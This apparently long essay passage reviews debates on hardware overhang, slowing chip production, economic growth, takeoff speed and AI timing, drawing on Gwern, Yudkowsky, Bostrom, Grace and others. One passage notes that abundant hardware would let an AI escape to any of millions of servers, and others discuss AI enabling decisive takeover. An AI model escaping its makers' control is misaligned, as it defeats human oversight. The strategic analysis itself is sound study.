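Gwern was sure that any deliberate slowdown would have to come from governments, and that they would not use force. He argued that terrorists could not do lasting damage to the industry, and that anyone ready to use violence for such a speculative goal had probably overestimated the danger. The United States didn't attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, when the threat was much clearer, so Gwern inferred that no country would ever attack chip factories to delay AI, which leaves regulation and treaties as the ways to slow computing.

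Gwern found some encouragement in the history of nuclear weapons. Many people had expected them to spread widely, but 67 years after Hiroshima he counted only eight nuclear powers. The countries that acquired them mostly built crude bombs. He concluded that it is easier to hold back the most advanced version of a technology than an old, simple one. Continuing Moore's law always requires the most advanced version, so a country that wanted to continue it alone would have to keep improving its factories, not just copy what others had built.

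China made Gwern pessimistic about limiting chip factories. The designer of a Chinese processor expected to catch up with Intel by about 2031, and emulation might become possible in the 2040s. By then the most advanced factories might all be in China. Gwern thought China was very unlikely to join a Western plan to limit them. Its government depended on economic growth, saw international agreements as weighted against it, and felt entitled to develop as the West had done.

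Slowing computing would also do serious harm. More expensive processors would hurt makers of simple devices and buyers in poor countries, and slower economic growth would lead to deaths. People would not notice the benefit, only that computers had not become faster.

A writer named Berglas proposed a moratorium on faster chips in a paper he worked on between 2009 and 2012. He thought a small team anywhere might write the program for an AI, whereas making chips takes large teams and huge investments. He compared chips to the fuel for nuclear weapons, which governments control because a bomb is relatively easy to make once someone has the fuel. According to a later survey that Gwern quotes, Berglas no longer believed that restricting hardware could work.

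Shulman and Armstrong considered agreements to slow AI itself. They thought countries had more to gain from these than from nuclear treaties in one respect, because a new nuclear power can be deterred, whereas merely developing an AI capable of an intelligence explosion endangers every country, through an accident or one state's military dominance. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. But if an intelligence explosion compressed decades of research into months, a lead of even a few months might let one country disarm its rivals.

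The same facts give countries a motive to cheat. The winner of the race would get most of the benefit, while everyone would share the risk of an accident. A country that broke a nuclear treaty could be punished afterwards, but one that secretly brought about an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore the punishment. Inspection would also be hard, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, and inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every participating country. If only cautious countries slowed down, the least cautious would take the lead.

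Chips would be easier to inspect than research, for the reasons Gwern gave, so a treaty limiting chip factories might be more realistic than one limiting AI research. Shulman and Armstrong's point about the motive to cheat would still apply. The treaty would also leave every existing computer in use, so it could keep a hardware surplus from growing but not reduce one that already existed.

Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that if one country gained a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, it could use its early AI systems to enforce safety rules and take the later steps slowly. This might sustain a slowdown, but only after that country had won the race.

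### Would slower economic growth help?

In June 2013, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote about economic growth, a much broader subject than chips, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* FAI stands for friendly AI, which he used to mean an AI designed to have safe goals and keep them as it improves itself. He had grown up believing that economic growth was one of the best things in the world, but he now suspected that slower growth would be good news because it would leave more time for safety research.

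Yudkowsky's argument depends on how well each kind of research can be divided among people. He thought friendly AI would require a long series of mathematical insights, each building on earlier ones, while developers of unfriendly AI could more easily combine many separately made pieces and make up the rest with computing power. A richer world has more researchers and computers, which speeds up work that can be divided but does little to speed up a long series of insights.

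Suppose capability research takes a million researcher-years and can be split among any number of people, while safety research takes 30 years however many people work on it. With 25,000 capability researchers, AI arrives after 40 years, and the safety work is ready ten years earlier. If a richer economy supports 50,000, AI arrives after 20 years, ten years before the safety work is done. The richer economy also pays for more safety researchers, but in this example they don't speed up the safety work.

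Yudkowsky said he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in 2035. He did not propose trying to slow the world economy. He thought such efforts would have very small effects, and many would be risky. His practical question was whether a good person should take or pass up opportunities to promote growth. He had been thinking of publishing his own ideas for raising growth, but hesitated to try something that would make everyone worse off if it succeeded.

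A commenter called Kawoomba replied first, pointing out that economic growth is only a rough guide to technological progress. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow growth but speed up research on military technology. Yudkowsky agreed. So even if Yudkowsky's argument is right, it is an argument for slower AI research, and a recession or a war is an unreliable way to achieve that.

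Another commenter, Luke_A_Somers, suggested that if Charles Babbage had built his mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, programming would have started much earlier and there would be no hardware overhang to worry about. Programmers would have had several extra decades to find the ideas while machines were still slow. The example counts against Yudkowsky's preference for delay in general, because it suggests that an early start in computing may help if software gains more from it than hardware does.

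### Does it help to slow everything equally?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, offered a different argument for slower economic growth. He supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI takes 2,000, and that each year people do 10 units of work on the unfriendly kind and one on the friendly kind. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If growth raises both amounts of yearly work by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Dai argued that people need time for something to change the situation, and growth leaves them less of it.

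His example doesn't depend on safety research being hard to divide. In both cases people have done only 100 of the 2,000 units of safety work when unfriendly AI arrives, because they always do a tenth as much safety work as other AI work. Slower growth helps only if something independent of growth shifts effort towards safety in the meantime. Yudkowsky suggested one candidate, the effective altruism movement, which was growing faster than the economy. The commenter owencb considered this the strongest single argument that growth might be harmful, but noted that faster economic growth might also make the movement grow faster.

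The computer scientist Paul Christiano was far more critical. He counted five claims on which Yudkowsky's conclusion depended:

- What matters most for the future is whether people build friendly or unfriendly AI.
- AI will arrive quite soon, and relevant work has already begun.
- The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI can keep its goals stable.
- Safety research is difficult mainly because its steps must follow one another.
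- A 1% rise in economic activity this year noticeably affects how many people work on AI in parallel.

Christiano gave none of the five claims a probability above one half, and he put the chance that all five were true at less than 1%. Even if they were all true, he guessed, an extra 1% of productivity for one year would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying by the 1% probability gives an expected loss of 0.00002%. He thought other effects of growth, such as a lower risk of war, would be far larger.

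Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable when split into enough steps. He considered the second claim irrelevant and treated the third and fourth as one, with odds of 2:1 to 4:1 in its favour. He gave the first claim odds of 5:1 to 10:1 and the last at least 10:1. Together, these odds imply a probability of roughly 50 to 66%, compared with Christiano's 1%. Most of the gap comes from the first four claims, which concern the nature of AI, not economics.

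Christiano also made a positive argument for growth. Speeding up everything equally would be neutral, he wrote, since the same events would happen sooner. But growth mostly speeds up what people are trying to do, such as teaching, research and improving government. It speeds up wars and accidents less, and doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters at all. A richer world would therefore reach any given level of technology after fewer wars and with better-educated people in charge. Yudkowsky answered that it would also have had less time to develop deep theories by then. He suggested comparing the real 2013 with a world that had reached the same stage of development by 2003, and found it far from obvious which was safer.

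This disagreement is about whether it helps to have fewer years before AI arrives. Faster growth could leave too little time for a theorist who needs ten years to think something through, but it would also leave fewer years in which a war could break out. Neither man had measured either effect. Yudkowsky said the weakest part of his case was that growth has many good effects, some of which might outweigh the harm. He confirmed in the thread that the debate had made him less certain, and Dai said it had made him less certain too.

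Another commenter doubted that safety research was as hard to divide among many people as Yudkowsky supposed. Peer review and similar institutions already let many people contribute to mathematics, even though each result builds on others. The commenter also suspected that richer societies spend a larger share of their money on work with no quick return, which would favour safety research over commercial AI. If so, economic growth could help safety research relative to commercial AI, even while it brought AI closer.

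### When chips and software slow together

The growth debate matters to the overhang because a weak economy would slow both chip progress and AI research. In the earlier example, chips double every two years and the software arrives twenty years after the hardware became affordable, so the project starts with about 1,000 copies. If chips double only every four years and the software still takes twenty, the project starts with 32. If software research also slows to half speed, the software takes forty years, chips double ten times, and the project again starts with about 1,000 copies.

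The surplus is 2^(*T*/*D*), where *T* is the number of years between affordable hardware and working software and *D* is the doubling time. Anything that lengthens *T* and *D* by the same factor leaves the surplus unchanged. Slower economic growth could therefore give safety researchers more time without making the takeoff gentler. Only a slowdown that affects chips more than software reduces the overhang.

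Slower chips might also delay the software, though the serial bottlenecks Sandberg described imply that the delay would be short. If the software in the example took thirty years instead of twenty, the project would start with about 180 copies. If brute-force computing can replace insight, the delay would be much longer. The hardware surplus might then stay about the same size, and the benefit of slower chips would be that developers had to understand more before they could build an AI.

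An early slowdown could do more than a late one. Suppose a human-level computer costs about 1,000 times too much today, so it becomes affordable in twenty years, and the software will be ready in thirty. By then, the affordable hardware could run 32 copies. If chips improve at half speed from now on and the software stays on schedule, the hardware becomes affordable only after forty years. AI then arrives ten years later, with enough hardware for only one copy. This is the best case for slowing chips, because people get both more time to prepare and a more gradual takeoff.

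It also requires the slowdown to last for forty years. If governments limited factories but let research on chips continue, better designs would accumulate without anyone producing them. After twenty years at half speed, a country that left the agreement might be able to make chips 32 times as powerful as everyone else's for the same price. The longer the agreement lasted, the more a country could gain by breaking it, and a breach would bring back the sudden surplus the agreement was supposed to prevent. The jump might be slower than this calculation suggests, since hard drives did not catch up with their old trend after the Thai floods. Even so, a lasting slowdown would have to restrict chip research as well as factories, and research is much harder to inspect.

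## Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2014: why faster hardware looked harmful

Gwern had examined whether anyone could slow computing, but only assumed for the sake of argument that someone should. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that faster hardware progress is probably bad for the world, at least from the perspective of someone who cares about all future generations. His argument draws on chapter 4, about how quickly a machine might go from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it, and chapter 14, about which technologies people should want sooner and which later.

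### How spare hardware speeds a takeoff

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He described its speed with a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement requires. Suppose the next improvement takes 1,000 researcher-years, so a team of 100 needs ten years to make it. The team could finish in one year if it hired 900 more people, which would raise optimization power tenfold, or if someone found a method that took only 100 researcher-years, which would cut recalcitrance tenfold.

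Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, pointed out in *Superintelligence 6* that the formula is true by definition, so it cannot be used to predict anything until somebody estimates how the two quantities will change. Bostrom therefore went through the ways of raising intelligence one at a time. Better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are hard to improve, since people put vast effort into it and the world becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year. The recalcitrance of AI algorithms is difficult to judge, but it could be very low if everything else is ready and only one insight is missing. An AI might also improve quickly by reading what people have already written, perhaps the whole internet.

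Hardware could also be an easy source of improvement, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. For example, if idle computers could provide as much improvement as 1,000 researcher-years of work, the project might get it within weeks. A hardware overhang is therefore a period of low recalcitrance, when the system is easy to improve, and it ends once the project has bought all the hardware for sale. After that, hardware improves at the pace of Moore's law, although Bostrom thought the installed stock might grow quickly if demand from AI pushed up prices.

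Idle computers can also raise optimization power, because copies of the AI can join the research. Bostrom used the word "crossover" for the point at which a system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. If one human-level AI joins a team of 100 equally good researchers, it does about 1% of the work. If the team has enough hardware for 1,000 copies, the copies do 91% of it, and the project passes crossover on the first day. Each gain in intelligence then adds to the effort behind the next one. Growth is exponential if optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, but if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the system gains only the same amount each year.

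Bostrom expected optimization power to rise once AI reached human level, partly because the AI's abilities would attract investment, and he thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely. In a review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) quotes Bostrom's caveat that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded".

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, presented an overhang as a possibility. In their scenario, chips keep doubling in power while the algorithms for general intelligence turn out to be "fiendishly difficult". The overhang depends on the software arriving last, which also matters for judging what Bostrom later wrote about chips.

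### Doubts in the reading group

Grace laid out the argument for a fast or moderate takeoff in ten steps, adding some assumptions that Bostrom had not stated. She didn't think the argument held. She considered the most controversial step to be the claim that once progress speeds up around human level, either it becomes explosive by itself or crossover is close.

She used Google to show how far away crossover can be. Suppose its engineers make the search engine 10% faster. Google's staff might spend a couple of minutes a day on searches, so they would save about 0.05% of their working time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. A product has to do much more of its makers' work before this feedback matters. The example is more convincing for AI below human level than for AI that can fully replace a researcher. Spare hardware could run more copies of such an AI, whereas Google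 can't use idle servers to add engineers.

Grace also looked for evidence that extra effort speeds up a technology. Rich countries' funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around the time of the 1979 oil crisis, but the measures of progress she found hardly responded, and some rose in nearly straight lines. She chose the example before she knew the result, so she did not select it to fit her doubts. But it covers only one field, and research money can take years to produce better products. The example is a reason to question how much new investment would accelerate human-level AI, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of suddenly giving a project a thousand times more researchers.

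Members of the group had already asked why developers would leave useful computers idle until AI reached human level. One of them asked the same about written content, since an AI that learned to read step by step would surely have read most of the internet along the way. In another comment, a member argued that two of Bostrom's three arguments about algorithms only explain why people might overestimate recalcitrance. The third, that a key insight might arrive last, could apply to any technology, but this seldom seems to happen on a large scale. One commenter concluded that developers had probably used up the overhangs already, and that each overhang could help only once. The argument for a fast takeoff would then depend on an enormous rise in optimization power, for which Bostrom had given no figures.

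Brundage reports a different doubt from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI progress might stall because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. Whales and elephants have larger brains than people but are not superintelligent. If Bengio is right, extra hardware would do little to make an AI smarter. The hardware could still run many copies of the AI, so an overhang would give the first developers a huge workforce of roughly human ability.

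### What faster chips would change

Grace's *Superintelligence 27* summarises chapter 14 of Bostrom's book. On her account, he first argued that faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which is probably bad because waiting seemed fairly safe compared with the transition to AI.

Bostrom called the danger of waiting a state risk and the danger of the transition a step risk. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a state risk accumulates for as long as people stay in a given situation. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. People therefore have a reason to leave a risky state quickly. A step risk comes from moving to a new state, and its size usually doesn't depend on how long the move takes. Whether to postpone or prolong the move depends on the particular risk.

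Suppose state risks are 0.1% a year, and the transition to AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe if it happened today, but 15% after ten more years of safety research. If people wait, they have a 99% chance of surviving the ten years and then an 85% chance of a safe transition. Their overall chance is 84%, compared with 80% if they go ahead now. If state risks are 1% a year instead, the chance of surviving the wait falls to 90%, and the overall chance to 77%. In this example, waiting improves the odds only if state risks are below about 0.6% a year.

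In a 2002 passage that Nielsen quotes in full, Bostrom still wanted superintelligence early and recommended pursuing information technology "as vigorously as possible". By 2014 he thought that the step risk of AI outweighed the risks it might remove, so he no longer saw its early arrival as a benefit.

His second argument was that with more hardware, developers need less understanding to build machine intelligence and are more likely to use brute force. Yudkowsky had made this point in 2006, and Bostrom agreed that it probably increases the danger.

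Third, more hardware makes a large overhang and a fast intelligence explosion more likely. Bostrom thought this had one benefit, which was that the leading project might pull far enough ahead of its rivals to become a singleton. He preferred that to several powers sharing control, and a single decision-maker at least has no rival to race against.

The same overhang has three bad effects. It gives people less time to respond during the transition. It also makes an AI's access to hardware harder to limit. If the AI needs a rare supercomputer, its makers can watch the few machines that could run it, but if ordinary servers are enough, it could escape to any of millions. Finally, it gives small projects, which Bostrom thought were less likely to care about safety, a better chance of winning. If the computing power for a human-level AI costs $1 billion, only governments and very large companies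 can try to build one. After ten halvings in price, it costs about $1 million, and thousands of groups can try.

The last effect makes the benefit of a singleton look doubtful. Abundant hardware makes it more likely that one project will dominate, but also that this project will be small and careless. Because the value of a singleton depends on who creates it, a higher chance of one is a weak reason to welcome an overhang unless the leading developers are also the careful ones.

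Bostrom also credited computers with making the internet possible, which helped people worried about AI find one another and develop the ideas in his book. He doubted that further hardware progress would add as much, since he thought hardware was "already good enough for a great many applications" that help people communicate and deliberate.

Bostrom concluded that, on balance, faster hardware progress looks bad from the impersonal perspective, which counts everyone who might live in the future. Brundage complained that the book gives little guidance on which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how to do it. This is true of hardware, since Bostrom gave reasons to regret rapid progress but did not work out whether anything could slow it.

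### People alive today

The conclusion can change on a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist now or will exist in any case. Most people alive today will die within a century, and advanced technology might save some of them. Bostrom accepted that this view favours speed. On the impersonal view, a few decades of delay matter little compared with the chance of losing all future generations.

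Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quantified the person-affecting case. He assumed that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once with a probability *x* of killing everyone gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97%. If the better medicine from superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would fall to 33%. He compared the choice to heart surgery for a patient who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

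The surgery comparison also suggests waiting for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence becomes less dangerous as safety research advances, but people keep dying during the wait. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and lengthens if the initial danger is high and safety improves fairly slowly. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because researchers would learn fastest with the real system to study.

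An overhang is still undesirable under this argument for speed. Bostrom warned that if AI development pauses while hardware and algorithms keep improving, a "massive" overhang could build up, and AI would advance explosively when the pause ended. People would also have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI systems. In an extreme case, the pause might last until anyone could run a dangerous AI on a home computer.

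Bostrom did not revise his 2014 verdict in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the online version, he explained that he had left the impersonal analysis for future work, which might never get done.

Grace noticed in 2015 that the person-affecting case for speed weakens as people's other prospects improve. If medicine gives existing people a reasonable chance of very long lives without superintelligence, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe. Bostrom's later calculations support this. In one example, people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most of them could expect to live that long.

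### Kenzi Amodei's objections

Grace discussed chapter 14 with Kenzi Amodei and published a summary of Amodei's disagreements. Amodei thought Bostrom was probably right that people should not celebrate faster hardware, but questioned two of his reasons.

Her first objection was that the state risks might be much higher than he believed. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen a sign of an alien civilisation. There must be at least one step between the formation of a star and the spread of a civilisation across space that almost nothing gets past. This step is called the Great Filter. It is no threat if humanity has already passed it, for example because life very rarely begins, but if it is still ahead, humanity will probably fail as well.

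Amodei added that one way of reasoning from our own existence makes a future filter more likely. Many more civilisations reach our stage if the difficult step comes later, so we should expect to be in such a universe. But the filter is probably not the sort of AI that Bostrom feared, because an AI that took control and spread through the universe would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. Amodei concluded that people should worry less about AI and more about whatever might destroy them before it arrives, including dangers nobody has thought of.

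One member of the group replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without going on to colonise space, so AI could still be the filter. Another thought that known dangers were far too weak to stop nearly every civilisation and took this as a sign that the filter is behind us. A commenter who shared Amodei's concern made a proposal that has little to do with faster chips. They wanted to speed up the development of self-replicating robots for use in space, because anything that spreads visibly has by definition got past the filter.

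The empty sky is therefore weak evidence about the risks of the next few decades. Even if a future filter exists, it might be another new technology, which faster computers could bring forward along with AI. In that case, faster computers would not shorten the dangerous wait. Amodei's argument works better as a warning that Bostrom's estimate of state risks could be far too low. In the numerical example above, raising the state risk from 0.1% to 1% a year was enough to reverse the advice.

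Her second objection was to Bostrom's suggestion that society already had enough hardware. People in the 1800s probably thought they had enough machines, and people in the 1960s probably thought they had plenty of computing power, but they could not foresee the benefits of having more. She argued that when a trend has produced benefits that were hard to predict, it is difficult to conclude that the benefits are nearly over.

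This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's confidence, but the same uncertainty applies to harms. Nobody in the 1960s could have listed all the ways computers would later be dangerous. The unforeseen benefits would also overturn his verdict only if they reduced existential risk by more than faster chips increase it. The internet may have reduced that risk somewhat by bringing AI safety researchers together, but it also helped AI developers work together.

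Grace suggested caution about the chapter because it relied on so many detailed lines of reasoning. A long chain of uncertain steps can easily fail. Bostrom's case against faster hardware is less fragile because early arrival, poor understanding and a large overhang could each be harmful without the others. But all three arguments depend on AI being dangerous, and he had no measurements to weigh any of them against the benefits of faster hardware.

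### Coupled technologies and Nielsen's criticism

Bostrom judged hardware by his principle of differential technological development. Applying the principle requires knowing which technologies are what Bostrom called coupled, meaning that developing one tends to lead to the other. His example was brain emulation, because research on it could produce neuromorphic AI first. Someone who judges emulation research only by how safe emulations would be overlooks this other possible result.

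Faster chips make emulation practical sooner, but they also help every other approach to AI, along with the simulations and experiments that safety researchers use. A country cannot get the first effect without the others. Bostrom's conclusion about hardware is therefore an estimate of the combined effect, and it could change if one of these effects became more important.

Nielsen thinks such changes are a general problem, and gives five examples of technologies that informed people classify in opposite ways. The ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack could devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter attacks. A missile shield looks purely defensive, but it may make the country that has it more willing to strike first. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or let companies and governments influence their minds. Vaccines could help a country launch a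 biological attack by protecting its own population. Some people see geoengineering as protection against warming, but in 2019 Bostrom warned against forms of it that would let individuals alter the climate on their own.

Nielsen reports that when he discusses such cases, people often say there is no ambiguity, but some call a technology obviously defensive while others call the same technology obviously offensive. He suspects that opinions follow whatever danger is getting attention. Many people worried publicly about nanotechnology in 2002 and about superintelligence in 2024, and their views on which technologies were protective changed with the worry.

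Bostrom's change of mind about computing supports this suspicion. He had good reasons, since he had come to see AI as the main danger. But a government that followed his 2002 advice would have spent the next twelve years making the problem he described in 2014 worse.

Nielsen also objects that differential technological development gives more influence to the people who build and understand technology, because it assumes that the cure for dangerous technology is more technology. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the protective technologies, although many people consider it a tool of tyranny. This criticism applies less to Bostrom's view of chips, because slower hardware would give technologists less to work with, but it would apply to any agency powerful enough to enforce the slowdown.

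Nielsen does not conclude that people should abandon the principle. He recommends judging each line of work repeatedly, using independent assessments from different sources, and studying past technologies whose good or bad effects surprised people. For chips, assessors would have to keep checking, among other things, whether hardware or software is limiting AI progress.

### If AI is waiting for hardware

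In the earlier example of a hardware-limited world, the program is ready long before anyone can afford to run it. Getting chips four years early brings AI forward from 2040 to 2036, still with enough hardware for only one copy. Bostrom's argument about the overhang doesn't apply here, because there are no idle machines for the AI to take over, small projects can't afford to compete, and the leader has no sudden surplus of hardware with which to become a singleton. The argument about brute force is also weaker, since the program already exists, although safety researchers have four fewer years to study it.

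The remaining effect of faster chips is that AI comes sooner. In the earlier example, the transition is 20% risky at first, and each further year of safety research removes half a percentage point. If AI arrives in 2036 at a risk of 20%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%. If it arrives in 2040, the transition risk is 18%. With state risks of 0.1% a year, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 81.7%, so faster chips are harmful. With state risks of 1% a year, it is 78.8%, so faster chips are beneficial.

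If AI is hardware-limited, Bostrom's verdict depends heavily on his belief that waiting is safe. A person-affecting view could also reverse it, because faster chips would bring life-saving technology four years closer. If AI is software-limited, these objections have much less force. Faster chips would hardly change when AI arrives, so they would neither shorten a dangerous wait nor save many people who would otherwise die before it. They would mainly enlarge the overhang. This weakens Amodei's first objection, since she also took the absence of visible alien civilizations as a sign that AI is harder to build than people think. If software is what makes it hard, faster chips are a poor way to escape the other dangers.

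The two limits can also apply together. Grace illustrated this with the board game Go, drawing curves along which different combinations of hardware and software play equally well.

Suppose human-level AI requires a combined millionfold improvement in hardware and software. If each doubles in quality every two years, both are about 1,000 times better after twenty years, and AI arrives. If hardware doubles every year instead and software keeps its old pace, AI arrives almost seven years sooner, with hardware about 10,000 times better and software only about 100 times better. The software is then a tenth as efficient as it would have been, which may also mean that its makers understand it less well. This happens even though the richest project still uses all the computing power it can afford, and so has no idle machines when AI arrives.

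In this case an overhang can appear soon after the AI does. When the AI or its makers find the tenfold software improvement that researchers had not yet made, the computers that ran one copy can run ten, without any new chips.

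## Arguments for earlier or faster AI, 2012–2016

Bostrom's case against faster chips left open whether people should speed up AI research. Few writers of the period recommended doing so, and those who came closest gave different reasons. If AI arrived sooner, less spare hardware might be available to it, and people now alive might live long enough to benefit. Safe AI could also protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so developing it sooner could reduce the years people spent exposed to them.

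Avoiding a hardware overhang is a reason to speed up AI software, but not chips. But people who want AI soon, whether to benefit those alive today or to protect against other dangers, have reason to welcome anything that brings it closer, including faster chips if hardware is what limits AI.

### Starting while computers are slow

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) gave the most direct advice to hurry. They were building OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They doubted anyone could guarantee that an AGI would act for human benefit, so they listed nine ways to improve the odds. The ninth was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

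Goertzel and Pitt wanted more of AGI's development to happen while practical work on it was still too slow to overtake research on AI ethics, as it was in 2012. They reasoned that the same ideas for an AGI would take longer to develop in 2012 than ten years later, because computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving.

Suppose that building an AGI takes 30 years at the pace 2012 tools allow, and that better tools double the pace every ten years. A project that starts in 2012 takes 16 years and finishes in 2028. A project that starts in 2022 takes only ten years and finishes in 2032. The early start gives ethicists six more years with a partly built system to study, but the AGI arrives four years sooner. Starting early is worthwhile only if ethicists learn at least 1.7 times as much in a year with such a system as in a year without one.

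Goertzel and Pitt thought people would have to revise most existing ideas about safe AGI as real systems appeared, and they wanted progress slow enough to allow this at every stage. They also wanted the first AGIs to consult people while improving themselves, even though this would slow the improvement.

Goertzel and Pitt feared that plentiful computing would let people who cared little about ethics rush ahead by brute force. They took faster chips for granted and wanted careful developers to reach AGI before the chips made it easy, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who had the same fear, saw it as a reason to regret faster chips. Goertzel and Pitt did not use the term "hardware overhang" or discuss how many copies of an AGI could run. They mentioned that an AGI improving its own algorithms might also acquire more hardware, but drew no conclusion about timing from this.

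Goertzel and Pitt saw little hope of slowing AGI down by law. They argued that governments could not ban AGI research without also banning useful, ordinary AI, because nobody could draw a clear line between the two. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definite conclusion. A ban might become popular after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, their term for an achievement that convinced the public that human-level AGI was close. But by then some countries would see too much advantage in carrying on, and they would be hard to catch. A failed ban might move the work to countries with less interest in ethics.

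Goertzel and Pitt's advice has a weakness, because starting a careful project early does not slow anyone else down. OpenCog's code was public, so a reckless group could wait for faster computers and then use it. They themselves imagined a cautious team and a hasty team competing with separate versions of the same code. If the careful project stalled, it would leave better software for whoever had cheap hardware later. Starting early therefore helps mainly if the careful project finishes first.

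Hurrying AGI also conflicts with another of their nine proposals. They wanted people with opposing views to use new internet tools to agree on the values an AGI should have. Those tools had to be ready before the first powerful AGI, so speeding up AGI would leave less time to build them.

### Aiming for a slow takeoff

Goertzel and Pitt focused mostly on the years before AGI. In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) considered what happens after AI reaches roughly human level. They called a takeoff fast if it lasted months, weeks or days, and slow if it lasted years or decades.

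In a slow takeoff, safety researchers could study the kind of AI that had actually arrived. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this might make safety work several times more valuable, since earlier research might turn out to be about the wrong kind of system. They also expected concern to spread through society once the danger looked close, so that people might do hundreds of times as much safety work as everyone had done before. Some research goes better when done in sequence, but they thought the quantity of extra work would probably matter more.

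Rival developers would also have time to catch up, so several powers would probably share control of advanced AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure whether this would be good overall. Shared control would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one, and the world's safety would depend less on any single AI, which might stop behaving well once it was strong enough.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people should "generally push towards" slow takeoffs whenever they get the chance, but that technical safety research should concentrate on fast takeoffs, because there would be little time for more research once one had begun. They tentatively suggested preferring neuromorphic AI to make a slow takeoff more likely. Such an AI would be harder for people to understand and control, but it might also have more difficulty redesigning itself. They did not mention spare hardware or suggest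 that AI should come sooner.

Someone could still combine their view with Shulman and Sandberg's forecast that an early AI takeoff would be gentler, and conclude that AI should come early. Suppose researchers will do 100 units of safety work before AI arrives, and a slow takeoff would let them do 20,000 more. If hurrying prevents 50 of the first 100 but raises the chance of a slow takeoff by one percentage point, the expected total rises by 150 units.

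This average is misleading because the loss matters most when the takeoff is fast anyway. Hurrying would then have halved the total safety work anyone will ever do. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted researchers to concentrate on fast takeoffs because each extra piece of work would matter so much in that case.

Writers were still arguing about this kind of trade in the 2020s. Some people wanted developers to draw as many abilities as possible out of existing AI systems, so that nobody would discover a large stock of unused abilities all at once. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this as a reason to advance AI and calls speeding up public progress "obviously bad" for anyone who thinks AI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

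In the discussion that followed, one commenter partly defended the argument. The commenter reasoned that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the dangerous stage forward by only half a year, because better chips, larger investments and the training of researchers all take time. Slower progress later would make up the other half-year. If a year close to the dangerous stage is worth two years now, the half-year gained later would offset the year lost now. The commenter thought that speeding AI up had probably been worthwhile until about the time of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and harmful since then.

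Another commenter, who worked at AI Impacts, thought that faster progress now probably means slower progress later, but saw reasons to be cautious. Researchers there had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies and had not found that progress slowed after a large advance. Their data were limited, and they had done no rigorous statistics. But if progress really doesn't slow after large advances, hurrying AI leaves less time to prepare without making the later stages any slower.

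### People alive today

People who expect to die before AI arrives may feel that a few extra years of preparation are too long to wait. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) included these people's interests among the aims of AI policy. It called for humanity to reach its full potential eventually, and preferably soon enough for people alive now to enjoy some of the benefits. Medicine might free people from ageing soon after superintelligence arrived, so for someone who cares strongly about their own survival or their family's, the value of a path to superintelligence could depend on whether it is fast enough to save them. Even people who did not live longer would gain from spending their last years in a far richer world.

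Bostrom and colleagues asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change the priorities of people who disagree about ethics and politics. They were not arguing for particular values, so they did not say how much weight speed should get. They noted that some selfish people might even prefer a delay. Someone who cares little about the distant future might want superintelligence only when they are about to die, since its arrival could be dangerous for a while. Besides speed, they recommended avoiding destruction by AI and preventing races in which developers neglect safety. Their argument for speed did not involve spare hardware.

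Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, noted that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. In a population of seven billion, that is nearly 70 million people. If superintelligence would prevent most deaths, a one-month delay could result in nearly six million deaths. Even a small change in its arrival date therefore matters a great deal to someone who gives priority to people alive today.

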